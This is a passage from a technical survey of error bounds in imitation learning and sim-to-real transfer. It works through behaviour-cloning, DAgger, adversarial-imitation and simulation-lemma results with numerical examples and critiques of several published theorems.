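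Ross and Bagnell published this bound, H²ε, in 2010. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) restates it, up to a constant, as R·H·ε, where R is the largest total reward of a run. With 1% error per step and 100 steps, H²ε is 100, which is the maximum loss.

A policy that is right 99% of the time can still incur the maximum loss if all its errors fall on the first step, so that ε_1 is 1 and every other ε_t is 0. Cowling's robot arm, which never left its rest pose, came close to this. If the errors are instead independent and evenly spread across the steps, and the policy never recovers after an error, the expected loss is about 37 out of a possible 100.

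Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, derive the discounted version in a way that separates the shift from its cost. Let d_π be the distribution of states in the occupancy of π, and let α be the total variation between the two policies' action distributions, averaged over the expert's states. A share 1−γ of d_π comes from the start states, and the rest comes from taking one step with π from d_π. Writing this down for both policies and subtracting gives

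TV(d_π, d_E) ≤ γ · TV(d_π, d_E) + γα, and so TV(d_π, d_E) ≤ γα/(1−γ).

On the right of the first inequality, the first term carries the existing difference forward by a step and the second adds the new one. Including the actions raises the limit to α/(1−γ). Finally, if no reward exceeds r_max in size, a total variation of τ between two occupancies changes the return by at most 2·r_max·τ/(1−γ). Together,

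|J(π_E) − J(π)| ≤ 2 · r_max · α / (1−γ)².

At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, the total variation between the state distributions can be as large as 0.99, so the policy may spend nearly all its time in states the expert never visits. The bound on the loss is 200·r_max, again the largest possible value. In their 2020 paper on adversarial imitation, Xu and colleagues give a three-state example in which the squared factor cannot be improved.

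### Asking the expert about the learner's states

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, changes the source distribution. The learner runs its current policy, the expert labels each visited state with the action the expert would take, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. The error rate is then measured on states that the learned policies reach.

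How much this helps depends on the price of a single mistake. The *recoverability* μ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards:

μ = max over s, a and t of [ Q^{π_E}(s, π_E(s)) − Q^{π_E}(s, a) ].

To get a bound, let the learned policy make the first t decisions of a run and the expert the rest. As t goes from 0 to H, the return goes from J(π_E) to J(π), and each increase in t hands one more decision to the learned policy. The return stays the same if that decision matches the expert's and falls by at most μ otherwise. So

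J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ μ · H · ε,

where ε is now the error rate on the policy's own states. With μ = 1, 1% error and 100 steps, the loss is at most 1 instead of 100. In an open field a late turn costs a drone little, because a good pilot can correct it. Among pillars one wrong turn can end the flight, μ can be as large as H, and the bound goes back to 100.

DAgger needs an expert who is available throughout training and knows what to do in states that a competent pilot would never enter. It also requires running half-trained policies. Many teams therefore keep using fixed demonstrations, so it matters whether the quadratic growth comes from behaviour cloning itself or only from its analysis.

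### Counting runs instead of steps

According to Foster and colleagues, much of the older bound's growth with the number of steps H comes from the analysis. Let p be the probability that the learned policy would have acted differently from the expert at some point in a run of the expert. The loss is at most R·p, where R is the largest total reward possible in a run. The older proof in effect replaces p with its upper limit H·ε, where ε is the average error rate per step, and then estimates ε from data. It is better to estimate p directly, by treating each demonstration as a single test that a policy passes only if it agrees with the expert at every step.

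Suppose the class F contains finitely many deterministic policies, including the expert, and training finds one that agrees with every recorded action. A policy for which p exceeds some value t passes n independent demonstrations with probability at most (1−t)^n, which is at most e^(−nt). The probability that any such policy in F passes is therefore at most |F|·e^(−nt). Setting this equal to δ gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

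J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ R · ln(|F|/δ) / n.

For 1,000 policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, p is at most 0.0099. Over 100 steps with a reward of up to 1 each, the loss is therefore at most 0.99, whereas the step-by-step bound from the same data is 99. The new bound depends on the horizon only through R, so it doesn't depend on the horizon at all if the rewards are scaled so that a whole run earns at most 1.

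Real networks seldom reproduce every action, and their training usually minimises the *log loss*, the sum of ln(1/π(a|s)) over the recorded steps. The main theorem of Foster and colleagues covers this case. The probabilities of the dynamics are the same for every policy, so minimising the log loss amounts to choosing the policy under which the recorded runs, taken whole, are most likely. Let P be the distribution of the expert's runs and Q that of the imitator's. Their squared *Hellinger distance* is

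D² = Σ ( √P(run) − √Q(run) )²,

summed over all possible runs, and standard theory for maximum likelihood gives D² ≤ 2·ln(|F|/δ)/n.

To connect D² with p, take a run that the expert can produce. Its probability under the imitator is its probability under the expert times q, the probability that the imitator picks the expert's action at every step. The average of q over the expert's runs is 1 − p, so

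D² = 2 − 2·E[√q] ≥ 2 − 2·√(1−p) ≥ p.

This argument implies the published theorem, J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 4R·D², and in fact gives a tighter bound. Errors do not compound because p, the probability that the imitator departs from the expert at least once, is the same whichever policy is in control. The proof therefore needs no extra term for the change of distribution.

The result depends on using one network for all time steps. With a separate network for each step, ln|F| grows in proportion to H, and the quadratic growth returns when every step has a reward. DAgger still helps in that case if μ is small. For shared networks, Foster and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a loss below order H/n, even if it can query an expert and μ = 1. Their example has only two states, two actions and two candidate policies.

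The expert must also belong to the policy class F. If the best policy in F still disagrees with the expert in a share ε₀ of steps, the lost reward can be of order R·H·ε₀. If the expert acts randomly, the lost reward falls only as 1/√n, and order H² demonstrations may be necessary unless mistakes have little effect on reward. Foster and colleagues add that training to minimise the number of errors is fragile when it stops short of the optimum, since an excess of ε₁ in that objective can reduce reward by R·H·ε₁, compared with about R·ε₁ for the same excess in the log loss. However, they measure the first excess per step and the second per run, so this difference is largely due to the units.

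Their experiments used horizons from 50 to 500 steps and scaled rewards so that the expert's average total was at most 1. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure with 17 state variables and six continuous joint commands, the imitator's loss hardly changed with the horizon. In the Atari game Beamrider it fell slightly, perhaps because longer runs contain more data. It rose a little in a car-racing task and clearly in a task of closing brackets in the right order. In these last two tasks, the norms of the expert network's weights also grew with the horizon, which suggests that the expert became harder to learn.

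The numerical guarantee is much weaker than these results. The walker's network has two hidden layers of 64 units and about 5,700 weights. If each weight is stored in 16 bits, ln|F| is about 63,000, and the published bound of 8R·ln(2|F|/δ)/n drops below R only after half a million demonstrations, while one of the walker experiments used 500.

### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Simchowitz and colleagues study systems in which the next state is a fixed function of state and action, and both are continuous. They require a strong form of stability. For any two runs with different starts and different actions,

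‖s_(t+1) − s′_(t+1)‖ ≤ C·β^t·‖s_1 − s′_1‖ + Σ_k C·β^(t−k)·‖a_k − a′_k‖, with β < 1,

where k runs from 1 to t. The effect of any disturbance therefore fades exponentially. This must hold both for the system left alone and for the system under the expert's control. Even so, they construct problems in which every algorithm that returns a smooth policy has an execution error of at least order

min{ 1.05^H · ε_n, 1/(M·L²) }.

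Here ε_n is the prediction error achievable with n demonstrations, and L and M bound the policy's slope and curvature. The policy may be deterministic or add noise that does not depend on the state. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. The result applies to offline reinforcement learning as well as to cloning, and it holds even if the algorithm knows the cost function.

The core of the proof is a pair of linear systems with coordinates x and y and commands u and v. For one choice of their parameter they are:

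System 1: x′ = 1.5x + 0.75y + u, y′ = −0.75x + v

System 2: x′ = −0.875x + 0.75y + u, y′ = v

With no commands, both systems settle at 0. The expert for System 1 applies u = −1.5x − 0.75y and v = 0.75x, and the expert for System 2 applies u = 0.875x − 0.75y and v = 0. Each expert brings its own system to 0 in one step. But x is 0 throughout these demonstrations, so both experts apply u = −0.75y and v = 0, and both systems respond in the same way. A learner therefore can't tell which system the robot is in, however many of these demonstrations it has.

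Near 0, a smooth imitator that copies this behaviour outputs approximately u = −0.75y + k·x, where k sets its response to deviations that were not in its training data. Each step then multiplies x by 1.5 + k in System 1 and by k − 0.875 in System 2. Stability requires k to lie between −2.5 and −0.5 in System 1, and between −0.125 and 1.875 in System 2. No value of k lies in both ranges. The best compromise, k = −0.3125, multiplies the size of x by 1.1875 per step in either system. After 40 steps, a deviation of 0.001 grows to about 1.

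System 1 is stable without any commands, but only because y pulls x back towards 0. An imitator that copies the experts cancels this pull. If it does not copy them, it incurs an error of order 1/(M·L²), which is the second term of the bound.

An imitator could learn a purely linear expert exactly from noiseless data, and would then never deviate from it. The full construction therefore starts half of the runs in a separate region where the expert applies a nonlinear correction. The demonstrations determine this correction only to within about ε_n, so the imitator has an error in x after one step.

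Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on a simulated version of the construction. During a single training run of ordinary behaviour cloning, the error on held-out demonstrations fell while the policy's performance when run got worse. Random commands did worse than the learned policies at first but better in the end, because their errors did not accumulate. *Diffusion policies*, which generate an action by removing noise from random numbers in several passes, did better than ordinary cloning. *Action chunking*, in which the policy predicts several actions and executes them all before observing the state again, improved diffusion policies further with chunks of four and eight actions.

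Chunking probably helps here because the policy does not react to its own errors within a chunk, so the natural stability of the system can damp them. State-dependent randomness helps for a different reason. In the system s′ = ξ·r·s + a, r > 1 is known but the sign ξ is not. A policy that chooses between r·s and −r·s by coin toss at each step has an even chance of moving the state to exactly 0, where it stays. With r = 1.1, only one run in 1,024 is still away from 0 after ten steps. Its deviation has grown about 2,700-fold, but if the loss on a run cannot exceed 1, such runs add less than 0.001 to the average. Randomness is only a partial remedy, because Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for a broad class of random policies with smooth averages, the execution error still shrinks more slowly with n than the prediction error does, under a measure of loss that gives extra weight to rare bad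 runs.

But if the system is unstable without the expert, the error can grow like 2^H until the cost reaches its limit, whatever the algorithm or type of policy, provided the state has enough dimensions (of order ln H). More informative data can still help. If the expert's states have a smooth density that is spread out in every direction, the execution error of ordinary behaviour cloning grows at most in proportion to H once its prediction error is small enough. Demonstrations with even small values of x would have been enough to distinguish the two linear systems, and adding noise to the expert's commands is one way to get such demonstrations.

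Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues developed both remedies, action chunking and exploratory data, further in a 2025 paper. They proved that chunking prevents errors from growing exponentially when the system is stable by itself, and that exploratory noise in the demonstrations can prevent this when only the expert keeps the system stable.

### Why the two results are compatible

The horizon-free bound is useful only if the imitator has a good chance of matching the expert exactly through a whole run. This is realistic when the policy chooses among nine joystick positions, as in Beamrider, but not when it sets a continuous turning rate, because a deterministic policy that commands 0.4999 where the expert commands 0.5 counts as wrong. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that n noiseless samples are enough to learn any function on [0, 1] with Lipschitz constant 1 to within about 1/n, but that in the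 worst case the probability of an exact match is still 0. In that case p is 1 and the bound R·p is just R, which is vacuous. The quadratic bound fails in the same way, since its ε is also the rate at which the imitator's action differs at all from the expert's.

Rounding the commands to a grid makes exact agreement possible again. But the rounding error then acts as the first deviation in x, and an unstable closed loop can amplify it just as fast.

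For continuous actions there is a different guarantee. If Q^π changes by at most L_Q per unit change in the action, then

|J(π_E) − J(π)| ≤ L_Q · Σ_t E‖π(s_t) − π_E(s_t)‖,

with the states drawn from the expert's runs. If the learned policy itself keeps the system stable with constants C and β, its own Lipschitz constant is L, and the cost of each step has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, then L_Q is at most C·(2+L)/(1−β). With C = 1, L = 1 and β = 0.9 this is 30, however long the run.

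The crucial condition is therefore that the learned policy stabilises the real system. The two linear systems prove that neither a stable system nor a stable expert guarantees this. Someone who knows the dynamics can restrict training to stabilising policies, but demonstrations alone may not contain enough information to identify them.

The Walker2d experiment falls between the two theories. The expert always took the mean of its action distribution, and an imitator almost never matches all six real numbers in that action exactly, so the horizon-free theorem does not strictly explain the flat curves. The curves may be flat because the walker's runs cover enough different states, or because its learned gaits happened to be stable. Foster and colleagues describe the usual assumptions as too coarse to explain instability in practice.

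### Matching the expert's occupancy

Adversarial imitation compares the states that the expert and the imitator visit, as well as their actions. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a discriminator network learns to distinguish the expert's state–action pairs from the imitator's, and the imitator receives a reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The imitator has to run in the environment or a simulator during training, but it needs no further input from the expert.

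If the total variation between the two occupancies is τ, the loss is at most 2·r_max·τ/(1−γ), as in the last step of the discounted derivation. The other factor of 1/(1−γ) was the price of inferring the shift in occupancy from the error in actions. Xu and colleagues prove a bound with a single factor of 1/(1−γ) for several measures of the difference between occupancies. For training on m state–action pairs with the neural network distance, they obtain

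J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ κ/(1−γ) · ( approximation error + estimation error + training shortfall ).

The coefficient κ is the smallest total weight needed to write the true reward as a constant plus a weighted sum of discriminators. If every discriminator were constant, the measured distance would always be 0, but the bound would not apply to a varying reward because no such sum could equal it.

The adversarial bound grows more slowly with the horizon than the bound for behaviour cloning, but it also shrinks more slowly with data. With m samples and discriminator outputs between −1 and 1, its estimation error includes 12·√(ln(2/δ)/m). The same paper bounds the loss of behaviour cloning by 2·r_max·ln(|F|/δ) / ((1−γ)²·m) when the expert is deterministic and belongs to a finite class. If γ = 0.99, r_max = κ = 1, δ = 0.05 and the class contains 1,000 policies, then at 1,000 samples the bounds are 198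 for cloning and 73 for adversarial imitation, out of a possible 200, ignoring the other adversarial terms. The two bounds are equal at about 7,400 samples, and at 100,000 they are 2.0 for cloning and 7.3 for adversarial imitation.

The experiments of Xu and colleagues fit this pattern. With only three expert runs on each of three simulated walking and running tasks, behaviour cloning fell behind GAIL as γ approached 1, but it was competitive when given many demonstrations. Penalising steep discriminators moderately also produced better imitators than penalising them heavily or not at all.

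The same reasoning applies to a learned simulator, which imitates the environment by predicting the next state. If the simulator is trained on one-step predictions, the bound on the error in a policy's return includes the square root of the model error multiplied by 1/(1−γ)². Adversarial training reduces this factor to 1/(1−γ), but the difference between the evaluated policy and the one that collected the data is still multiplied by 1/(1−γ)².

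An error of "1%" means something different in each of these bounds. For 100 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the largest losses are:

| What the 1% refers to | Largest loss |
|---|---|
| Wrong actions, as a share of steps, in the expert's states | 100 |
| Wrong actions, as a share of steps, in the policy's own states, each costing at most 1 | 1 |
| Expert runs in which the policy would disagree at least once | 1 |
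| Total variation between the two occupancies | 1 |

The figure in the first row is the easiest to measure, because it needs only held-out demonstrations.

### Networks trained on optimal-control solutions

Some controllers are trained to imitate an optimal-control solver instead of a person. Given the dynamics and a start state, the solver can find the best sequence of actions, but often too slowly for use in flight. A network trained on many such solutions responds almost at once. However, its training states all lie on optimal trajectories, and the network's small errors take it off them.

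In this setting, the expert that DAgger needs is always available, because the solver can start from any state. Long, Han and colleagues use the solver this way in a method they call enhanced sampling. They run the network up to an intermediate time, solve the control problem again from the states it reaches, and add the new solutions to the training data.

*Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) estimates the size of the drift for a network that assists a stabilising controller. If the network's error pushes a one-dimensional state by 0.01 at every step, and the closed loop multiplies any deviation by φ per step, the deviation settles at 0.01/(1−φ). This is 0.1 for φ = 0.9 and 1 for φ = 0.99. Near an optimum the extra cost grows with the square of the deviation, so it is 100 times as large for φ = 0.99 as for φ = 0.9. The analysis linearises the system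 around the ideal trajectory and is valid only for small deviations. In Lippi's simulations of an oscillator with a stiffening spring, networks with fixed weights drifted away, while limited updates during operation reduced the drift.

Another 2026 result follows the action error through a whole run without linearising. He, Filipovic and Gonon (2026), in *Random Feature Neural Networks for Stochastic Optimal Control*, compare a network π with a benchmark policy π* under the same random disturbances. Let e be the largest difference between the two policies' actions in any state. Suppose the next state changes by at most L_s per unit change in the current state and L_a per unit change in the action, and π* has Lipschitz constant L*. If the two runs are a distance D_t apart at step t, their actions differ by at most L*·D_t + e, and hence

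D_(t+1) ≤ Γ·D_t + L_a·e, with Γ = L_s + L_a·L*.

If D_1 = 0, the distance after t steps is at most L_a·e·(1 + Γ + … + Γ^(t−1)). If the loss is Lipschitz, this gives a bound on the difference in expected cost.

This argument avoids the distribution shift by requiring the network to be accurate in every state it could reach, not just on average over the training states. The bound also doesn't depend on whether feedback shrinks or amplifies deviations. Take s′ = s + 0.1a with the benchmark policy a = −s, which shrinks deviations by a factor of 0.9 per step. With an action error of 0.01, the true deviation never exceeds 0.01. But Γ is 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1, the same as for the policy a = +s, which drives the state away from 0, and the bound after 50 steps is 1.16.

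He and colleagues apply the bound to networks with N random, fixed hidden units, in which training adjusts only the output weights. For n simulated runs, the expected shortfall from the benchmark is at most a constant times

1/√N + √( N·(1 + ln N)/n ).

More hidden units reduce the first term of the bound and increase the second. With 10,000 runs, the best width is of order 33 units. The bound shrinks only as (ln n/n)^(1/4), where n is the number of runs, so halving it takes more than 16 times as many runs. Its constant may include the system's Lipschitz constants raised to powers that grow with the horizon. The experiments covered control problems with up to 100 state variables and hedging a financial option. The estimated shortfall generally fell with width and sample size, and fixing the hidden units helped when simulated runs were scarce.

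Requiring accuracy in every state assumes that the states stay within a bounded region, but Gaussian noise can push them outside it. In *Neural feedback approximation for stochastic control with degenerate diffusions*, Bokanowski, Chassagneux and colleagues (2026) give a bound that adds a term for runs that leave the region to the error of approximating a near-optimal policy inside it and the shortfall of training. They do not need the assumption, made in earlier work, that the density ratio between the states a policy can reach and the training states is bounded. Deterministic dynamics usually violate that assumption because they put all the probability of the next state on a single point. The tradeoff is that their convergence theorem gives no rate, because it does not limit how steep the near-optimal policy may have to be.

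These bounds limit the loss over a fixed horizon, whereas a stability guarantee can apply for as long as the controller runs. Li, Swensen and Hosseinzadeh (2025), in *Provably-Stable Neural Network-Based Control of Nonlinear Systems*, train a network to imitate a controller that looks one step ahead using a known model. At every step, the imitated controller must lower a *Lyapunov function*, a measure of how far the state is from its goal, by at least θ times the distance to the goal. Roughly, if the errors of the model and the network together raise this function by at most η per step, it still falls whenever the distance exceeds η/θ, and the state ends up in a neighbourhood of the goal of about that size. Li and colleagues prove that the network brings the state into such a neighbourhood, and that a single design parameter controls its size. They also tested the network on a small commercial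 drone. The proof requires knowing the dynamics, which the imitator of the two linear systems did not.

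## When the dynamics, start states or observations change

The bounds for imitators compare two policies in the same environment. When an engineer moves a controller from a simulator to a robot, the policy stays the same but the environment changes, and small errors in the simulated physics can add up over a run. The basic tool for this case is the *simulation lemma*, an exact formula for the difference in return.

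### The simulation lemma

Let P_S and P_T be the transitions of the source and the target, and let V_S and V_T be the value functions of the same policy π in each. Rewards and start states are the same in both. The first reward cancels, which leaves

V_T(s) − V_S(s) = γ · E[ E_T[V_T(s′)] − E_S[V_S(s′)] ].

The outer expectation is over the action, while E_T and E_S draw the next state s′ from P_T and P_S. Adding and subtracting E_S[V_T(s′)] splits the right-hand side into

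γ · E[e(s, a)] + γ · E[ E_S[V_T(s′) − V_S(s′)] ], with e(s, a) = E_T[V_T(s′)] − E_S[V_T(s′)].

The second part is the original difference one step later, in a state that the source produced, so it splits in the same way. Repeating this for every step gives

J_T(π) − J_S(π) = Σ_t γ^(t+1) · E[e(s_t, a_t)] = γ/(1−γ) · E[e(s, a)], with (s, a) drawn from ρ_S.

The quantity e(s, a) is the one-step model error, measured in value. An error in the simulated physics therefore matters only if it occurs in states that the policy visits and changes the policy's expected return afterwards.

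Swapping S and T gives a second version, which uses real states and the simulator's value function. Neither version can be computed from the simulator alone, because the first requires V_T, which nobody knows before deployment, and the second requires states from real runs.

To get a bound, we limit e(s, a) by a distance between the two next-state distributions. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, V_T lies between 0 and r_max/(1−γ), and total variation gives

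|J_T(π) − J_S(π)| ≤ γ·r_max/(1−γ)² · E[TV(P_S, P_T)].

If V_T changes by at most L_V per unit of distance between states, the duality of the Wasserstein distance gives

|J_T(π) − J_S(π)| ≤ γ·L_V/(1−γ) · E[W₁(P_S, P_T)].

Both expectations are over ρ_S. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes bounds of these two types as hard to compare. The second contains 1/(1−γ) only once, but it is not necessarily tighter, because L_V can also be of that order. For a given system, the two can be compared using the ratio W₁/TV, which is the average distance that the displaced probability has to travel. The Wasserstein bound is tighter if this distance is less than the range of V_T divided by L_V, and the total-variation bound is tighter if it is more.

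If γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 100. If the value also changes by at most 100 per metre, the break-even distance is 1 m.

| Error in the simulated step | TV | W₁ | Total-variation bound | Wasserstein bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step lands 1 mm off, without randomness | 1 | 0.001 m | 9,900 | 9.9 |
| One real step in 10,000 throws the drone 5 m; the simulator has no such gusts | 0.0001 | 0.0005 m | 0.99 | 4.95 |

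No gap can exceed 100, so the total-variation bound is vacuous for the small constant error. For the rare gust, it is five times tighter than the other bound.

The Wasserstein form fails if the value function has no finite Lipschitz constant L_V, and the contraction paper argues that this is the usual case. For example, a robot at the boundary between recovering and falling can lose all its later rewards after a small push to its leg. Even a finite L_V is hard to verify and may be very large.

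The lemma also suggests how to use a simulator that is itself a learned network. One can start many short simulated runs, called *branched rollouts*, from recorded real states instead of simulating whole runs. An earlier analysis implied that these branches should be long when the model is nearly perfect. For both random and deterministic dynamics, the contraction paper proves an error bound that grows with the expected branch length, which favours short branches.

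### Compounding through the closed loop

Wang and colleagues derive a bound whose constants come from the dynamics and the policy rather than an unknown value function. They draw all the random numbers for an episode before it starts. The next state is then a deterministic function of the current state, the action and a random number ξ_t, and the same random numbers can be used in both environments.

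Suppose the next state changes by at most L_s per unit change in the state and L_a per unit change in the action, and the policy has Lipschitz constant L_π. Define

ν = L_s + L_a·L_π.

This is the constant Γ from the analysis of random-feature networks, with the running policy in place of the benchmark policy. Suppose also that the two start states differ by at most ε, and that the two transitions differ by at most ζ for every state, action and random number. The distance D_t between the two runs then satisfies D_(t+1) ≤ ν·D_t + ζ, and so

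D_t ≤ ν^t·ε + ζ·(ν^t − 1)/(ν − 1).

A reward with Lipschitz constant L_r turns these distances into a difference in return. Theorem 1 of the paper adds the sampling gap. With probability at least 1−δ, for every policy in the class, the difference between the expected return on the target and the average return over n training episodes is at most

Rad + L_r·ζ·Σ_t γ^t·(ν^t − 1)/(ν − 1) + L_r·ε·Σ_t γ^t·ν^t + O( c·√(ln(1/δ)/n) ),

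where Rad is the Rademacher complexity of the returns and c is the width of their range. The table gives the two shift terms for γ = 1, L_r = 1 and steps numbered from 0 to 50.

| ν | Start states shifted by 0.01 | Dynamics shifted by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 4.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.51 | 12.8 |
| 1.1 | 12.8 | 123 |

If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the total cannot exceed 51, so the last entry is vacuous. A shifted start adds error once, which then shrinks or grows, whereas a dynamics error adds new error at every step. At γ = 1 and equal shifts, the formulas of Wang and colleagues make the dynamics term larger over long runs for any ν below 2, including values below 1, but the start term is larger at ν = 2 or above. This differs from their remark that the dynamics term is larger as long as ν exceeds 1.

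For an infinite horizon with γν < 1, the dynamics term becomes γ/(1−γ) · L_r/(1−γν) · ζ. This is the Wasserstein form of the simulation lemma, because L_r/(1−γν) is a Lipschitz constant for the value function and W₁ is at most ζ. The theorem thus gives a value for L_V, which the lemma leaves unspecified, but it assumes smooth dynamics.

Like Γ, the constant ν does not account for the direction of feedback. In the earlier example of s′ = s + 0.1a with the stabilising policy a = −s, ν is 1.1, although the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop is 0.9. The table's bound on the gap is therefore 123, while the true gap cannot exceed 4.1. The proof also works with the closed-loop constant, but computing it requires a good model of the dynamics and the policy together.

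The sampling part of the theorem contains the same series, because a small change in the weights perturbs every step, much as a change in the physics does. For a policy with m parameters in a bounded region, the complexity is of order β·√(m/n), where β is proportional to Σ_t γ^t·(ν^t − 1)/(ν − 1). Wang and colleagues also give a PAC-Bayes bound for the sampling gap but leave open how to extend it to changed environments, which robust PAC-Bayes bounds address.

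The experiments tested the theory on synthetic systems, in which randomly generated matrices map the state, action and noise to the next state. A network chose the actions. It was trained on 128 episodes and tested on 128, each 128 steps long. Further experiments shifted either the start states or the transition in the test environment.

| Size of shift | Gap, start states shifted | Gap, dynamics shifted |
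|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.481 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.477 | 451 |
| 100 | 0.659 | 8,260 |
| 1,000 | 0.532 | 73,300 |

Without a shift, comparable policies had gaps of 0.47 to 0.55, so moving the start states had almost no visible effect. The contrast between the columns fits the theorem qualitatively. However, the dynamics term is proportional to the shift, so a term large enough to cover the gap of 73,300 at a shift of 1,000 must be at least about 73 at a shift of 1, which overestimates the measured gap of 11. In a separate test, increasing the number of policy parameters from 65,600 to 1.1 million doubled the sampling gap, from 0.20 to 0.42, while √m quadrupled. Random matrices have no contacts, delays or crashes, so these results are weak evidence about the size of the gap for a robot.

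The theorem also excludes systems with discrete states, where a tiny change in a probability can send a run to a different state, so no Lipschitz constant exists. Contact between a foot and the ground causes similar jumps.

### New observations of the same states

A policy that uses a camera can fail in a new place even if the physics is unchanged. Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding How to Reduce Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, extended the theorem to this case. An encoder φ turns each image into features, and the policy acts on the features. On the target, a distractor f changes the image, for instance by replacing the background. If the features never move by more than ϱ, that is, ‖φ(f(s)) − φ(s)‖ ≤ ϱ for every image s, the bound has one additional term:

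L_ra · L_π · ϱ · (1 + γ + … + γ^(H−1)),

where L_ra is the most the reward changes per unit change in the action, and L_π is now the policy's Lipschitz constant with respect to the features. This term grows only in proportion to the horizon when γ = 1. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the distance between the features in training and in use matters most, because ϱ is the only factor in the bound that one can control.

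The term covers only the effect of a changed action on the reward of the same step. If the reward depends on the state alone, L_ra is 0 and so is the term, however much the distractor changes the policy's actions. In a real run the changed action also alters the next state, which has the same effect as a dynamics error of up to L_a·L_π·ϱ. In the example system, with ϱ = 0.01, L_ra = 1 and 51 steps, the published term is 0.51. The missing effect can add as much as 0.41 if the closed-loop factor is 0.9, and the formula with ν = 1.1 would give a bound of 12.3 for it.

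The experiments match the narrower reading because only the backgrounds changed, not the trajectory. The team trained three existing algorithms, DrQ, SVEA and PIE-G, on clean images of a walking figure and a finger that spins an object, then tested them with videos playing in the background. SVEA and PIE-G had already performed better than DrQ in new surroundings, and their features and actions also changed less than DrQ's in these tests.

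The change in actions is more informative than ϱ. Dividing all features by ten and multiplying the policy's first-layer weights by ten reduces ϱ tenfold without changing any action, because L_π rises to compensate. An encoder that gives every image the same features achieves ϱ = 0, but no policy could steer using those features. L_π can also be controlled during training, contrary to the paper's remark.

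### Penalising uncertain steps

The simulation lemma can guide training as well as limit the damage afterwards. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, use it for robots that must keep a total discounted cost C, such as the cost of collisions, below a budget d. They train on many simulators with randomised physical parameters. For each simulator i with transition P_i and occupancy ρ_i, the Wasserstein form gives

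C_T(π) ≤ average over i of { C_i(π) + γ·L_C/(1−γ) · E[W₁(P_i, P_T)] },

where L_C is the Lipschitz constant of the expected future cost and the expectation is over ρ_i. The correction is an average over visited states and actions, so it can become part of the cost of each step. If a policy stays within the budget under this increased cost in simulation, it also stays within the budget in reality.

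Randomisation without such a penalty can fail even when every simulator is close to reality. In an example from the paper, the robot makes one choice and then stays permanently in one of two states. One state gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 per step, and the other gives neither. In all the simulators, action A leads to the costly state with probability 0.55 and action B with probability 0.50. In reality the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.55. With γ = 0.99 and a budget of 54.45, training selects A, whose expected cost equals the budget in simulation but is 59.40 in reality. The excess of 4.95 equals the correction from the lemma, so the inequality cannot be improved in general.

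An engineer can compute neither L_C nor the distance to the real dynamics. As and colleagues therefore replace the correction with λ·v(s, a), where λ is a weight and v is the variance of the next state across a set of randomised simulators. They prove that the true distance is at most a multiple of v plus two terms. The first shrinks as the number of simulators grows. The second does not, and is proportional to an assumed upper limit on the KL divergence between the real dynamics and the mixture of simulators. If the real motor has a delay that no simulator includes, this divergence can be infinite even when the simulators agree closely, so a small v is not evidence that the policy is safe.

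The safety theorem thus holds for the ideal penalty, and for λ·v only if λ·v is at least as large as that penalty. It also assumes that the expected future cost is Lipschitz. On the walking robot, however, the cost jumps from 0 to 1 when any joint enters the outer quarter of its range, and the expected future cost will usually jump too.

SPiDR performed better in experiments than this gap in the theory might suggest. Policies for a remote-controlled car and a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, were trained entirely in simulation, and each was then evaluated in five trials on the car or ten on the robot. SPiDR stayed within the cost budget on both, while ordinary domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but clearly exceeded it in reality. Widening the randomised throttle range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make ordinary randomisation safe in a simulated version of the car task,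 and training with a budget of zero did not make it safe on the real car. In six simulated tasks, SPiDR's penalty exceeded the actual difference in cost.

To choose λ, As and colleagues start with a large value and lower it in tests on the real robot until the cost approaches the budget. Only the first, most cautious policy comes from simulation alone, so the claim of safety without real data applies only to that policy, and only if the initial λ is large enough.

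### Mixtures of simulators

Varying the mass or friction in one simulator doesn't change how it computes contacts. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) train one humanoid robot policy simultaneously in IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis. They define a simulator's gap as the largest difference between simulated and real return over all policies in a class, and bound it by γ·L_V/(1−γ) times the largest Wasserstein distance between a simulated and a real step. They also give a theorem that a mixture of simulators has a gap no larger than that of the best single simulator.

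The proof assumes that some mixture is strictly closer to reality than any single simulator, and that the weights minimise the mixture's distance from reality. The statement is false for arbitrary weights, because if one simulator were perfect, mixing in an imperfect one would increase the distance. The assumption also requires more than that reality lies between the simulators. Suppose the real foot always lands at one point, simulator A puts it 1 cm to the left and simulator B puts it 1 cm to the right. The average of the two landing points is exact, but every draw from the mixture is still 1 cm off, so the Wasserstein distance remains 1 cm. Mixing helps if the simulators err in different situations. If A is wrong by 1 cm only when the robot jumps and B only when it turns, an equal mixture halves the largest distance.

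A second step in the proof treats the upper bound as tight and so infers a smaller gap from a smaller bound. This inference fails when the class contains only policies whose return happens to be unaffected by the larger physical error. The proof therefore establishes only a smaller upper bound, under the stated assumption. The theoretical mixture also reselects the simulator at every step, whereas each of PolySim's parallel environments runs in a single simulator.

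Lei and colleagues trained the policy on 14 motions and tested it in MuJoCo, a fourth simulator not used in training. They counted a run as a failure if the body's average position error ever exceeded 0.5 m.

| Training simulators | Success in MuJoCo |
|---|---|
| IsaacSim | 3.6% |
| IsaacSim and Genesis | 10.0% |
| Genesis | 12.1% |
| IsaacGym | 50.0% |
| All three | 56.4% |

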